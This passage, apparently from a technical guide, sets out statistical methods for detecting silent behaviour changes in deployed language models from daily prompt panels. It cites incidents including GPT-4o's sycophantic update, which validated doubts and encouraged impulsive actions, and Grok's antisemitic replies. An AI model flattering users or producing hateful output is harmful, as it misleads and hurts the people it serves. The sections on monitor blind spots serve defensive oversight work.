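Some models allow drift within a regime. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) describes a run-length method whose parameters can drift between changepoints and return to their prior when a changepoint occurs, and tests methods of this kind on data with both drift and jumps. Wendelberger and colleagues add a straight-line trend to each regime. Both approaches are useful for prediction but risky for safety monitoring, because a model that allows for drift will adapt to a refusal rate that falls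 a little every week and never raise an alarm. The operator should also compare each month's average with the original baseline.

### Using a control

Many of these faults affect the measurement rather than the model, and the operator can detect them by sending the same panel at the same time to a control model whose behaviour should not change. An open-weight model on the operator's own hardware is tested with the same scripts and refusal classifier, so its results expose faults in those. A pinned older version from the same provider may also share the monitored model's server load and safety filters.

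Subtracting the control's count removes whatever the two series have in common, but it adds the control's own noise. If both have variance σ² and correlation r, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r), which is smaller than σ² only when r is above 0.5. With independent noise, subtraction doubles the variance and halves the daily evidence. A weakly correlated control is more useful for explaining an unusual day. Wendelberger and colleagues suggest that quality flags could set the probability of an outlier for each observation. Similarly, the operator could raise the assumed probability of a fault from 1% to, say, 50% on days when the control is also abnormal. This can identify a fault on its first day, even if it lasts a week. But a provider may change a filter for all its models at once, so a control from the same provider could hide a genuine change.

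### The remedies on the same faults

The last table compares the remedies on the panel with known rates of 4% and 10%. Every fault or shift begins on a Tuesday, and all other days have 4 refusals.

| Monitor | 20 refusals on one day | 100 refusals on one day | 10 refusals for three days | Lasting shift to 10 a day | Lasting shift to 30 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | Wednesday | Tuesday |
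| Threshold 0.5, four-day lag | None | False alarm | False alarm | Saturday | Saturday |
| Threshold 0.9999 | None | False alarm | None | Saturday | Tuesday |
| Fault model, threshold 0.85 | None | None | False alarm | Wednesday | After about six months |
| β = 0.15, threshold 0.5 | None | None | False alarm | Thursday | Following Tuesday |

Even with outliers, a higher threshold works better than the lag. Both detect the shift to 10 on Saturday, but the higher threshold also avoids a false alarm during the three-day fault and detects the shift to 30 on its first day. The lag does better when a single day has exactly 21 refusals, which triggers a false alarm with the higher threshold but not with the lag. Both methods fail on the day with 100 refusals.

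The fault model handles every one-day fault, but it fails on the shift to 30 because its rate is fixed at 10%. With the Beta(1,9) prior and the same threshold of 0.85, it detects the shift to 30 on Wednesday and the shift to 10 on Thursday. For the three-day fault, the operator needs either a control or to wait until the fault has passed.

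## How model updates arrive, and which ones a lag can miss

Waiting for a three-day fault to pass is sensible when the fault is in the refusal classifier. But if a provider released a bad update on Tuesday and withdrew it on Friday, the panel's counts would be the same. Users would have received different answers for three days, and an operator who waited would have raised no alarm.

Byrd and colleagues simulated only clean switches, in which every observation after the change comes from the new regime. Real updates may also arrive in stages, affect only some requests or disappear within days. The next table shows how three monitors respond to each type of change, using the panel with known rates of 4% and 10%, a daily hazard of 1/100 and counts equal to their averages. One monitor raises an alarm when the probability that the model is in the new regime today reaches 0.5. Another applies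 the same threshold to the probability that the model was already in the new regime three days ago. The third, the persistence rule, requires 8 or more refusals on two days in a row.

| Shape of change | Refusals per day | Current probability | Three-day lag | Persistence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean switch | 10 from Tuesday | Wednesday | Friday | Wednesday |
| Staged rollout | 4.6 for two days, 7 for five days, then 10 | Next Tuesday | Next Tuesday | Next Wednesday |
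| Fault in a tenth of requests | 4.6 from Tuesday | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Fault reversed on Friday | 10 for three days, then 4 | Wednesday | Friday | Wednesday |

In the staged rollout, the new version answers a tenth of requests, then half, then all of them. The lag adds no delay here. The counts of 7 refusals slowly raise the probability of a change to 18% by Monday, and after 10 refusals on Tuesday, the most likely explanation is that the change began several days earlier.

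### A change reversed within the lag

The calculation for the reversed fault allows the refusal rate to return to 4%, again with a hazard of 1/100. The next table shows the daily results. The fourth column is the smoothed changepoint probability for Tuesday, and the last is the filter's probability that the current run length equals the number of days since Tuesday, P(r_t = ℓ).

| Day | Refusals | New regime today | A change on Tuesday | Current run began on Tuesday |
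|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Wednesday | 10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Thursday | 10 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Friday | 4 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Saturday | 4 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Sunday | 4 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

The last two columns differ by the probability that another change has followed Tuesday's. With a five-day lag, the decision about Tuesday comes on Sunday. The backward pass then gives a 72% probability of a change on Tuesday, but P(r_t = 5) is only 3%, so an alarm based on it alone does not go off. The filter's output still reflects the event, with a 63% probability on a run that began on Friday, when the rate returned to normal. An operator who adds up the probabilities of all run lengths shorter than the time since the last confirmed baseline gets 74% on Sunday without a backward pass.

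In the previous section, a five-day lag removed the alarm for a three-day fault with these same counts. The changepoint model there allowed only one permanent change, so each normal day after the fault was evidence that nothing had changed. A lag can therefore suppress the alarm for a brief change or only delay it, depending on whether the changepoint model allows reversals.

A hazard of 1/100 is probably too low for a reversal, because providers tend to withdraw bad updates quickly. If the new regime has a 1 in 10 chance of ending each day, Sunday's smoothed probability rises to 0.92. The hazard then depends on the run length, so the backward pass needs the corrected weights.

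A persistence rule has no equivalent way to recover a brief change. If it requires four high days in a row, a three-day change never triggers it, however large the shift.

### Rollouts and partial faults

When an update reaches only part of the traffic, the average shift is proportional to the share of traffic updated, and the evidence is roughly proportional to the square of that share. The table uses the earlier delay formula, with a permitted false-alarm probability of 0.001 and a hazard of 0.01.

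| Share of requests on the new version | Refusal rate | Evidence per day, D | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 3.35 | 2 days |
| 50% | 7% | 0.96 | 7 days |
| 25% | 5.5% | 0.26 | 25 days |
| 10% | 4.6% | 0.045 | 126 days |

These delays apply only if the operator's model includes the diluted rate. If the detector is set for a rate of 10%, an average count below about 6.6 is evidence against a change, so evidence for a change accumulates only after the update reaches about 43% of requests. Most rollouts will pass 10% of requests long before 126 days are up, so in practice the operator detects the later stages.

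The table also assumes that each request has an independent chance of reaching the new version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes the company's routing as "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tend to go to the server that handled the first. If a provider assigns whole accounts to a version, one operator in ten gets a clean switch and the other nine get no change. If the assignment is redrawn daily and covers the whole panel, a count of 10 or more occurs about once every 16 days instead of once every 146. The fault model from the previous section would classify most of those days as isolated faults. Sending each prompt in a separate session, spread over the day, makes the panel more representative of the traffic.

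Gradual releases may become more common. After its problems in spring 2026, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make its coding agent, Claude Code, less capable. Gradual rollouts limit how many users a bad version reaches at first, but they also make the early stages harder for any one customer to detect.

### Changes that lasted hours or days

Some of the most serious documented changes were over before a daily monitor with a three-day lag could have reported them. Two involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. According to an xAI statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's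 salary, and stopped within hours. A panel of questions unrelated to South Africa could have revealed this through the share of answers that mentioned the country, which is normally close to zero, but the panel would have had to run every hour or so.

The second change began at about 11 PM on 7 July 2025, when an update brought old instructions back into use. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the team noticed the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. A panel run once a day would have had a two in three chance of running during those hours and could not have run twice. A rule requiring two bad days would therefore have missed the change, and a robust likelihood might have discounted the one bad result as an outlier.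 For behaviour this serious, a person should review a single bad answer immediately, without waiting for a changepoint probability.

One of the instructions that xAI blamed told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so a panel of neutral questions might not have revealed the instruction's effect. A suitable metric would have been the share of hateful replies to a fixed set of provocative threads. What Grok found online could also change its answers. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". A panel with web search on can therefore detect changes in the web as well as in the model.

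A slightly longer fault lasted 56.5 hours. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic as saying that a faulty rollout of its serving software reduced the quality of some Opus 4.1 responses from 17:30 UTC on 25 August 2025 to 02:00 on 28 August. Two or three daily panels would have run in that time. Anthropic mentions malformed responses and problems with tool calls, so the share of tool calls that fail to parse would have been a natural metric.

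OpenAI's sycophancy update lasted longer and affected far more people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version was noticeably more eager to please, validating doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

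OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. A monitor of user ratings could therefore have recorded the change as an improvement, and a detector that responded only to falling ratings would have missed it.

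A better metric is how often the model endorses a bad plan or a false belief in a fixed set of prompts. Suppose the update had raised this count from 4 to 10 in 100, starting on Friday. The current probability would have reached 0.90 on Saturday, a day before the problem was clear to OpenAI. A three-day lag would have delayed the verdict about Friday until Monday, when the rollback began. The prompts would have had to run in ChatGPT itself, because a pinned model in the API might not have changed.

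### Faults in a fraction of requests

Anthropic's postmortem covers three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. The longest began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of requests affected, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. It corrected the routing on 4 September.

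An accuracy panel would probably have missed this fault. Suppose a misrouted request was half as likely to get a correct answer, and the panel resembled LiveNerf's, with a baseline of 58% and daily noise of about 4 points. The initial fault would have lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points, which is undetectable. With 16% of requests misrouted, accuracy would have fallen by 4.6 points and detection would have taken about ten days, but the worse phase lasted only six days and averaged a smaller share than that.

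Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. But the provider, unlike its customers, can test each group of servers separately. The shift was at full size on the misconfigured servers, however small their share of the traffic.

The other two faults came from deployments on 25 and 26 August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, and Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September. The other was a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable token. Anthropic rolled that back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

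Stray characters are much easier to monitor than accuracy, because a healthy model almost never produces them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) traced a similar problem in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, where answers switched language mid-sentence, to a bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Suppose the rate was exactly 0.25%, and a healthy model switches language once in 100,000 answers. A daily panel of 100 prompts would then contain an affected answer about once every four days, and that one answer would be about as strong evidence of a change as a day with 12 refusals. If the operator measured only accuracy, with LiveNerf's noise, collecting enough evidence would take almost ten years.

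Most of the complaints about Codex had no such clear cause. Tibo's team found slightly worse results on some older hardware, and a growing share of sessions so long that Codex had to summarise and restart them, which reduced its accuracy. A changepoint detector on user satisfaction might have dated the decline to a particular week, even though no single change caused it.

A user wrote in a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, that OpenAI had acknowledged and fixed a fault that moved about 3% of some subscribers' turns to a smaller model, GPT-5.5-mini. If the smaller model refused 10% of the panel's prompts, the overall refusal rate would rise only from 4% to 4.2%. *API-TAIL* was designed for partial substitution and would suit this case better.

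### Several changes at once

In spring 2026, three faulty changes to Claude Code and their reversals made six changes in 47 days. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and reversed this on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. From 16 to 20 April, a line in the system prompt limited the length of the model's text. Anthropic's API was unaffected, so a panel run through the API would have missed all three faults.

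This is far more often than the estimated one change in 420 days for a commercial endpoint. The period is not typical, since it is known only because so much went wrong, but it suggests that a product built around a model needs a higher hazard than the model's endpoint does. Three of the six changes were followed by another within a week. If one metric had responded to all six, an alarm based only on P(r_t = 7) would have missed those three.

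No single metric would have covered all of them. The lower reasoning effort would have shown up in the number of output tokens, as it did when NinjaHawk made a similar change deliberately. In an outside audit of 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files, Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first towards editing it straight away (InfoQ, 2026), so the number of files read before each edit could have been tracked daily as another metric. The deletion bug would not have appeared in an ordinary panel, because each prompt opens a new session that is never idle for an hour.

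The April instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words, so a word count would probably have revealed it on the first day. Its effect on quality was harder to measure. Anthropic saw no decline in several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in one of them. The instruction was live for four days, and with LiveNerf's noise, a 3-point drop takes about 24 days to detect.

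Other changes accumulate from one release to the next. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins. Use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and rose again with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its rate per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere. A word count for each personality would have shown the rise most clearly. The monitor would also have needed to compare each release with the original baseline, because a detector that restarts after every release uses each new level as its baseline.

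The next table compares six of these changes with a hypothetical daily panel and a three-day lag.

| Change | Time live | When the company noticed | Lagged verdict on the first affected day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | Next morning | At least two days after it ended |
| Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 56.5 hours | Not stated | After it ended |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 5 days | Two days after full release | As the rollback began |
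| Claude Code prompt, April 2026 | 4 days | Within 4 days | Around the day of the reversal |
| Claude Code deletion bug, March 2026 | 15 days | Cause confirmed after more than a week | No shift in single-prompt sessions |
| Sonnet 4 routing, August 2025 | 30 days | After about three weeks | Shift too small at first |

User reports helped uncover most of these problems. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) finds the same pattern more widely. Existing monitoring failed to flag 53% of 36 AI incidents that could be verified from public records. That percentage is only a rough guide, because it covers incidents that eventually became public and because Bajaj counts one of the six categories of failure as silent by definition. Changing the lag or threshold does not help when the chosen metric does not move, as in a system Bajaj cites whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the diversity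 of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

### What providers disclose

An operator who knows when an update will arrive can prepare for it, but providers often don't say. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine model providers on 29 questions about topics such as versions, changelogs and safety evaluations. One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked the evidence. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI out of a possible 37, with an average of 16.4.

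| Practice | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Use version or date identifiers | 9 |
| Publish a changelog | 8 |
| Document a version that customers can pin | 5 |
| Describe behaviour changes in existing models | 3 |
| Flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| List which version each alias points to | 2 |
| Let outsiders verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

(The text of the study gives four providers for behaviour changes, but its scores give three.)

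The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how many updates went unannounced. It does show that the absence of a changelog entry is weak evidence that nothing changed. Verifying a model's version is technically possible, at least for hosted open models. Replicate, one of seven hosting companies in the study, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, so customers can check that they are using the version they tested.

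Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. An operator should check those terms before publishing results from a panel.

In the study's history of the DeepSeek alias "deepseek-chat", the underlying model went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, or about one every two months. This gives a rough daily hazard of 1 in 60 for aliases that update automatically, seven times the estimate for commercial endpoints in general.

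### Using a known release date

The simplest way to use a release date is to raise the hazard on that day, which requires no correction to the backward pass. Suppose the operator expects one release in five to change refusals, and the panel was certainly normal on Monday. The hazard for a Tuesday release is then 0.2 instead of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm at 8 refusals instead of 12. If the refusal rate has risen to 10%, the chance of detecting it on the first day goes from 30% to 79%. However, the monitor also raises a false alarm on about 5% of harmless releases, or roughly one every four years for an alias that changes every two months.

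A new version does not always reach the operator on the announced date. GPT-4o's update took two days to roll out, and Anthropic's routing fix of September 2025 did not reach all of the company's own platforms until 16 September. If the release could arrive on any of four days, a hazard of 5.4% on each day gives the same total of 20%. Ten refusals on the first day then raise the probability of a change to 0.62, compared with 0.88 when the date is certain.

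The operator should not lower the hazard to zero on the other days, because the method then can't place a change on those days, whatever the counts are. A routine load-balancing change, which no release note would have mentioned, made Anthropic's routing fault far worse. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that the person who changed Grok's prompt in May had circumvented its code review.

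A planned before-and-after test is better still when both versions are available at once. The operator sends the same prompts to each version on the same day, which removes weekly cycles and most temporary faults from the comparison. To distinguish a 4% refusal rate from 10% with 80% power at the 5% significance level, a standard test needs about 280 answers from each version, or three runs of the panel. This takes about an hour and doesn't require a lag. Detecting a rise from 4% to 5% takes about 6,700 answers from each version. If the old version disappears when the new one arrives, the operator has to use the recorded daily panels as the "before" sample.

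Chishti and colleagues propose making such tests a condition of adopting an update. In their example, a coding assistant has to pass more than 95% of its database tests, always produce correctly formatted data and commit no security violations. Checking these limits reliably takes many runs. If a new version has no failures in five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

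In an early and widely cited before-and-after comparison from 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, as Chishti and colleagues report. Two tests three months apart can't show whether the change came in one step or several. The fall also doesn't necessarily mean that the model became worse at programming, because code can fail to run directly when the model adds text around it.

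## Controlling the false-alarm rate

The alarm thresholds for the refusal panel assume a known refusal rate, independent days and a daily hazard of 1/100. Veeravalli and Banerjee prove that if an operator raises an alarm when the probability of a change reaches 0.95, at most 5% of alarms will be false. Their proof requires that the change times follow the prior and the counts follow the assumed distributions. If either assumption is wrong, the calculated 0.95 is no longer the true probability that the model has changed.

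The next table shows approximate results for the panel with a threshold of 0.95. The monitor always uses an assumed quiet rate of 4% and an assumed interval of 100 days between changes. The interval of 2,100 days is the earlier illustrative figure for updates that affect refusals.

| True quiet rate | True gap between changes | Average run length to false alarm | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
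| 4% | 100 days | about 25 years | 1% |
| 4% | 2,100 days | about 25 years | 20% |
| 5% | 100 days | about 1 year | 20% |
| 5% | 2,100 days | about 1 year | 85% |

A wrong prior makes real alarms rarer without changing the number of false ones. A wrong likelihood is worse, because one extra refusal a day makes false alarms about 25 times as frequent. A week of trial panels estimates a 4% rate with a standard error of 0.7 points, so an error of one point is plausible.

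The false-alarm target also needs a time scale. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three common criteria: the average run length to a false alarm, the probability of a false alarm by a set date, and the probability of one over the whole stream. A monitor with an average run length of 1,300 days has about a 24% chance of a false alarm in its first year and will certainly raise one eventually. The package described in *gridcp* (2026) can set a threshold by simulation for a chosen average run length or for a false-alarm probability over a finite stretch. An operator who uses the second option has to choose a stretch as long as the planned monitoring, because a 5% probability over 100 steps becomes 17% over 365 and 99% over 10,000 if the chance of an alarm is the same at every step.

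### Replaying quiet days

When the changepoint model is doubtful, the operator can measure how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The operator splits a stretch of quiet days in two, runs the whole monitor over the first part, and chooses the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the target. The operator then checks the false-alarm rate on the second part with the same threshold, because a threshold usually looks better on the data used to choose it.

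*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives a procedure for the first step. The procedure cuts the quiet scores into blocks, joins randomly chosen blocks into many artificial quiet streams, and records the highest value that the detection statistic reaches in each stream. For a target of 5%, the threshold is the lowest value that at most 5% of these maxima reach. If no threshold meets the target, the procedure rejects the monitor's settings. Resampling blocks instead of single days preserves any correlation between neighbouring days. For a panel with a weekly cycle, all blocks should start on the same weekday and last a whole number of weeks.

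The replay must include the lag. With a three-day lag, the program must judge Tuesday using only the counts through Friday, and date any alarm to Friday. An easy mistake is to smooth the entire stored series at once, which lets each day's estimate use weeks of later data. The lagged monitor also needs its own threshold, because a lag lowers the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Replays only rearrange the recorded quiet days, so they can't show how often higher counts occur. The highest count in 60 normal days is typically about 9 refusals. A one-day limit of 12 would then never raise a false alarm in the replays, although its true average run length is about 1,500 days. If a monitor raises no alarm in T quiet days, the operator can be 95% confident only that its average run length is at least T/3. Confirming an average run length of 1,300 days this way would take about 3,900 quiet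 days, or nearly 11 years. Running the panel 20 times a day quickly provides more data on sampling noise, but all 20 runs share that day's server faults.

The quiet days may also contain an undetected change. At the estimated rate of one endpoint change in 420 days, a 60-day stretch has a 13% chance of containing one. Tracking log probabilities could help exclude such stretches. After a genuine update, the operator needs new quiet data because, as Xie notes, old calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt under the new regime.

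### Calibrated detectors on conversations

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) calibrated five standard detectors on language-model data. CUSUM and Page–Hinkley add up deviations from a baseline. EWMA tracks an average that gives recent values more weight. DDM flags an error rate well above its lowest level so far, and ADWIN compares the averages of older and newer data. The changes occurred within or between conversations, not through updates to a deployed model, and Şenol tested neither the run-length method nor a lag.

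For each detector, Şenol chose the most sensitive threshold whose false-alarm rate on unchanged streams was at most 5%. In the first study, three models solved 48 mathematics problems that arrived piece by piece, with or without their own earlier replies in view. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69%. Şenol then replayed the sessions as streams that switched from one condition to the other, setting the thresholds on 2,000 shuffled streams and checking them on 2,000 others. The best detector found the switch in 6.7% of streams, barely above the 5% limit on false alarms.

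The second study used 100-turn conversations in which a model had to keep track of a budget, an inventory or something similar. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. The conversations meant as quiet data were therefore deteriorating too, and for accuracy, most settings had no threshold that met the 5% target. Other metrics gave little warning. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between the reasoning in its repeated attempts at a question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement between the final answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was lost.

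Şenol also gave the models a correct summary of the task at each turn, which prevented the collapse and left only planned changes in difficulty. CUSUM on accuracy then detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. Detection was poor partly because the monitor averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, and some changes came at turn 34. When Şenol removed this wait and inserted artificial drops at turn 31, a revised CUSUM detected 45% of 30-point drops by turn 33, while the original detected none.

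The rest of the problem was a lack of data. If accuracy falls by δ from p₀ to p₁, a test on W turns from each of m conversations can detect the fall reliably only if

δ ≥ [z₁₋α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / √(mW).

Here α is the false-alarm probability and β is the probability of detection. The table shows the smallest detectable drop from 80% accuracy, with W = 20, α = 5% and β = 80%. For the third column, α is divided among the 67 turns at which an alarm could occur. The last column comes from simulations of the detectors.

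| Conversations pooled | One test | 67 tests | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points | about 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points | 10 points |

The planned changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points, so a single conversation was too short to reveal them. A daily panel can detect such changes much more easily because it pools 100 answers at each step. The models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may not collapse in this way. The formula still applies to any model.

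### CUSUM

CUSUM needs no prior for the date of the change. It keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + log L(x_t)), with W_0 = 0.

The alarm goes off when W_t reaches a threshold b. On the panel, a day with 4 refusals subtracts 2.5 from W_t, a day with 10 adds 3.4 and a day with 12 adds 5.3. With b = 6, the Tuesday with 12 refusals raises W_t to 5.3, and two normal days bring it almost back to zero. A real shift to 10 refusals a day raises W_t to 3.4 on Tuesday and 6.7 on Wednesday, when the alarm goes off.

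Shiryaev's rule minimises the delay averaged over a prior. Without a prior, we need another way to compare detectors. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, Gary Lorden proposed in 1971 to require a minimum average run length to false alarm and then minimise the worst-case average delay over all change dates and all data before the change. Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to the minimum when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal. Ritov (1990) reached the same result in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure* by showing that CUSUM is the Bayesian solution for a particular way of generating the change date.

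The result requires independent observations, a single change, and known distributions before and after the change. Under these conditions, no lagged rule with the same average run length can have a shorter worst-case delay. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) studies repeated changes between two known distributions, a setting that would fit an update the provider later withdraws.

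CUSUM's worst case is also easy to simulate. Its total never falls below zero, so the delay is longest when the total is zero at the time of the change. The operator can therefore start each simulated stream at the change, with the total at zero, and average the times to alarm.

The closely related Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the evidence for every possible starting date instead of keeping only the best one:

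R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × L(x_t), with R_0 = 0.

As the hazard approaches zero, Shiryaev's rule becomes a rule under which the operator raises an alarm when R_t reaches B. The average run length to false alarm is then at least B. L(x) averages 1 on quiet days, so R_t grows by an average of 1 a day, and its average value at the alarm equals the average number of days before the alarm. That value is at least B because the operator raises the alarm only once R_t reaches B.

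### Monitors built on betting

That argument requires only that the daily multiplier average 1 on quiet days, so the multiplier doesn't have to be a likelihood ratio. Suppose a gambler starts a new game with $1 every day and in each game bets repeatedly that the refusal rate has risen. If the bets are fair or unfavourable on quiet days, no strategy makes money on average until the model changes. The gambler's wealth in one game is an e-process, and large wealth is evidence of a change.

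*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) combines these games into a monitor. An e-detector is a nonnegative statistic M_t that satisfies a bound when nothing has changed: its average value at any stopping time T is at most the average of T. If the monitor raises an alarm when M_t ≥ 1/α, its average run length to a false alarm is therefore at least 1/α. The total wealth across all the games is an e-detector of the Shiryaev–Roberts type, and the wealth in the most successful game is one of the CUSUM type. The guarantee holds for any sample size and does not require data from different days to be independent.

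The choice of bet determines how much the operator has to assume. The next table compares two multipliers on the panel. Both use an alarm threshold of 1,000, which guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 days.

| Daily multiplier | 4 refusals | 10 refusals | 20 refusals | Alarm after a shift to 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio L(x) | 0.08 | 29 | 520,000 | Third day |
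| 1 + 0.2 × (x − 4) | 1 | 2.2 | 4.2 | Eighth day |

The delays assume the total is zero when the change arrives. After a monitor has run for some time, the total is usually above zero, so the second version detects the change a day or two sooner.

The second multiplier is a fair bet whenever the expected count is 4, whatever the distribution of the counts. Prompts may be refused together, as they would if a server fault affected many of them. This generality comes with a delay of up to five days. The likelihood ratio also allows prompts to have different refusal rates. If the prompts are independent and their rates average 4% or less, the ratio's average on quiet days is still at most 1. The guarantee therefore still holds when a mixture of easy and borderline prompts makes the binomial distribution inaccurate.

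Both versions allow some kinds of dependence, but they require the expected count on each day, given all the earlier days, to be at most 4. A weekend rate of 8 violates this condition, and so does a disturbance that carries over from one day to the next. An operator could use the weekend rate as the baseline for weekends, or set one higher baseline for every day and accept slower detection.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate their method on eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball scores. They assume only that the margin of each game is less than 80 points and that the team's average margin was at most −1 before the change. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the monitor detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

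Text is harder to bet on because nobody knows in advance what will change. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor learn what to bet on. Before each new item arrives, the monitor uses the earlier items to choose a function f that should be high after the change and low before it. The return on the bet is

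f(x_t) − (1/m) Σᵢ f(zᵢ),

where z₁ to z_m are quiet examples set aside for calibration. The monitor may not use these examples to choose f, or the comparison would be biased. Because they only approximate the quiet average, the false-alarm guarantee becomes exact only as m grows. In the experiments, 30 examples were enough. Unlike Shin and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues assume that the items are independent.

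They tested four adaptive monitors. The first used embeddings, which represent each item as a list of numbers, and the second used features extracted from them. In the third, a language model proposed yes-or-no questions about the items. The fourth averaged the first and third. The fixed monitors used a measure chosen in advance.

| Data | Change | Fastest adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions |
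| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Average of two monitors |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Average of two monitors |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI | A real model update | Average of two monitors and embeddings |

At the same guaranteed average run length, the adaptive monitors generally detected changes sooner than the fixed ones. Knowing the topic in advance did not always help. On the restaurant reviews, a fixed monitor aimed at ambiance was slow, apparently because the text written to represent ambiance matched the reviews poorly.

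The clinical notes are the most relevant case because the change was a real update to a deployed product. Zhou and colleagues drew notes and doctors' edits from the 60 days before and after a known update at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitor's questions showed that doctors restructured the drafts less often and removed less unnecessary material after the update, which matched the doctors' reports. A refusal count would have missed these changes. The experiment did not include the run-length method, and building streams from the two periods may have removed slow trends that a live monitor would face.

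### A run-length detector with guarantees

The run-length method of Adams and MacKay has no comparable guarantee. In *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay*, Alami, Maillard and Féraud (2020) wrote that analysing its false alarms and delay was still an open problem, and they devised a restarted version to make the analysis possible. This version raises an alarm when a later starting point improves the log probability of the data by more than log(1/η) over the original one. It then discards the old data and starts again. The parameter η replaces the hazard.

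Their first theorem covers yes-or-no data and limits the probability of any false alarm before the next change to δ, provided that η is small enough. Their second theorem limits the delay. For a shift of size Δ, after a long quiet period, the limit is approximately

log(1/η) / (2Δ²) observations.

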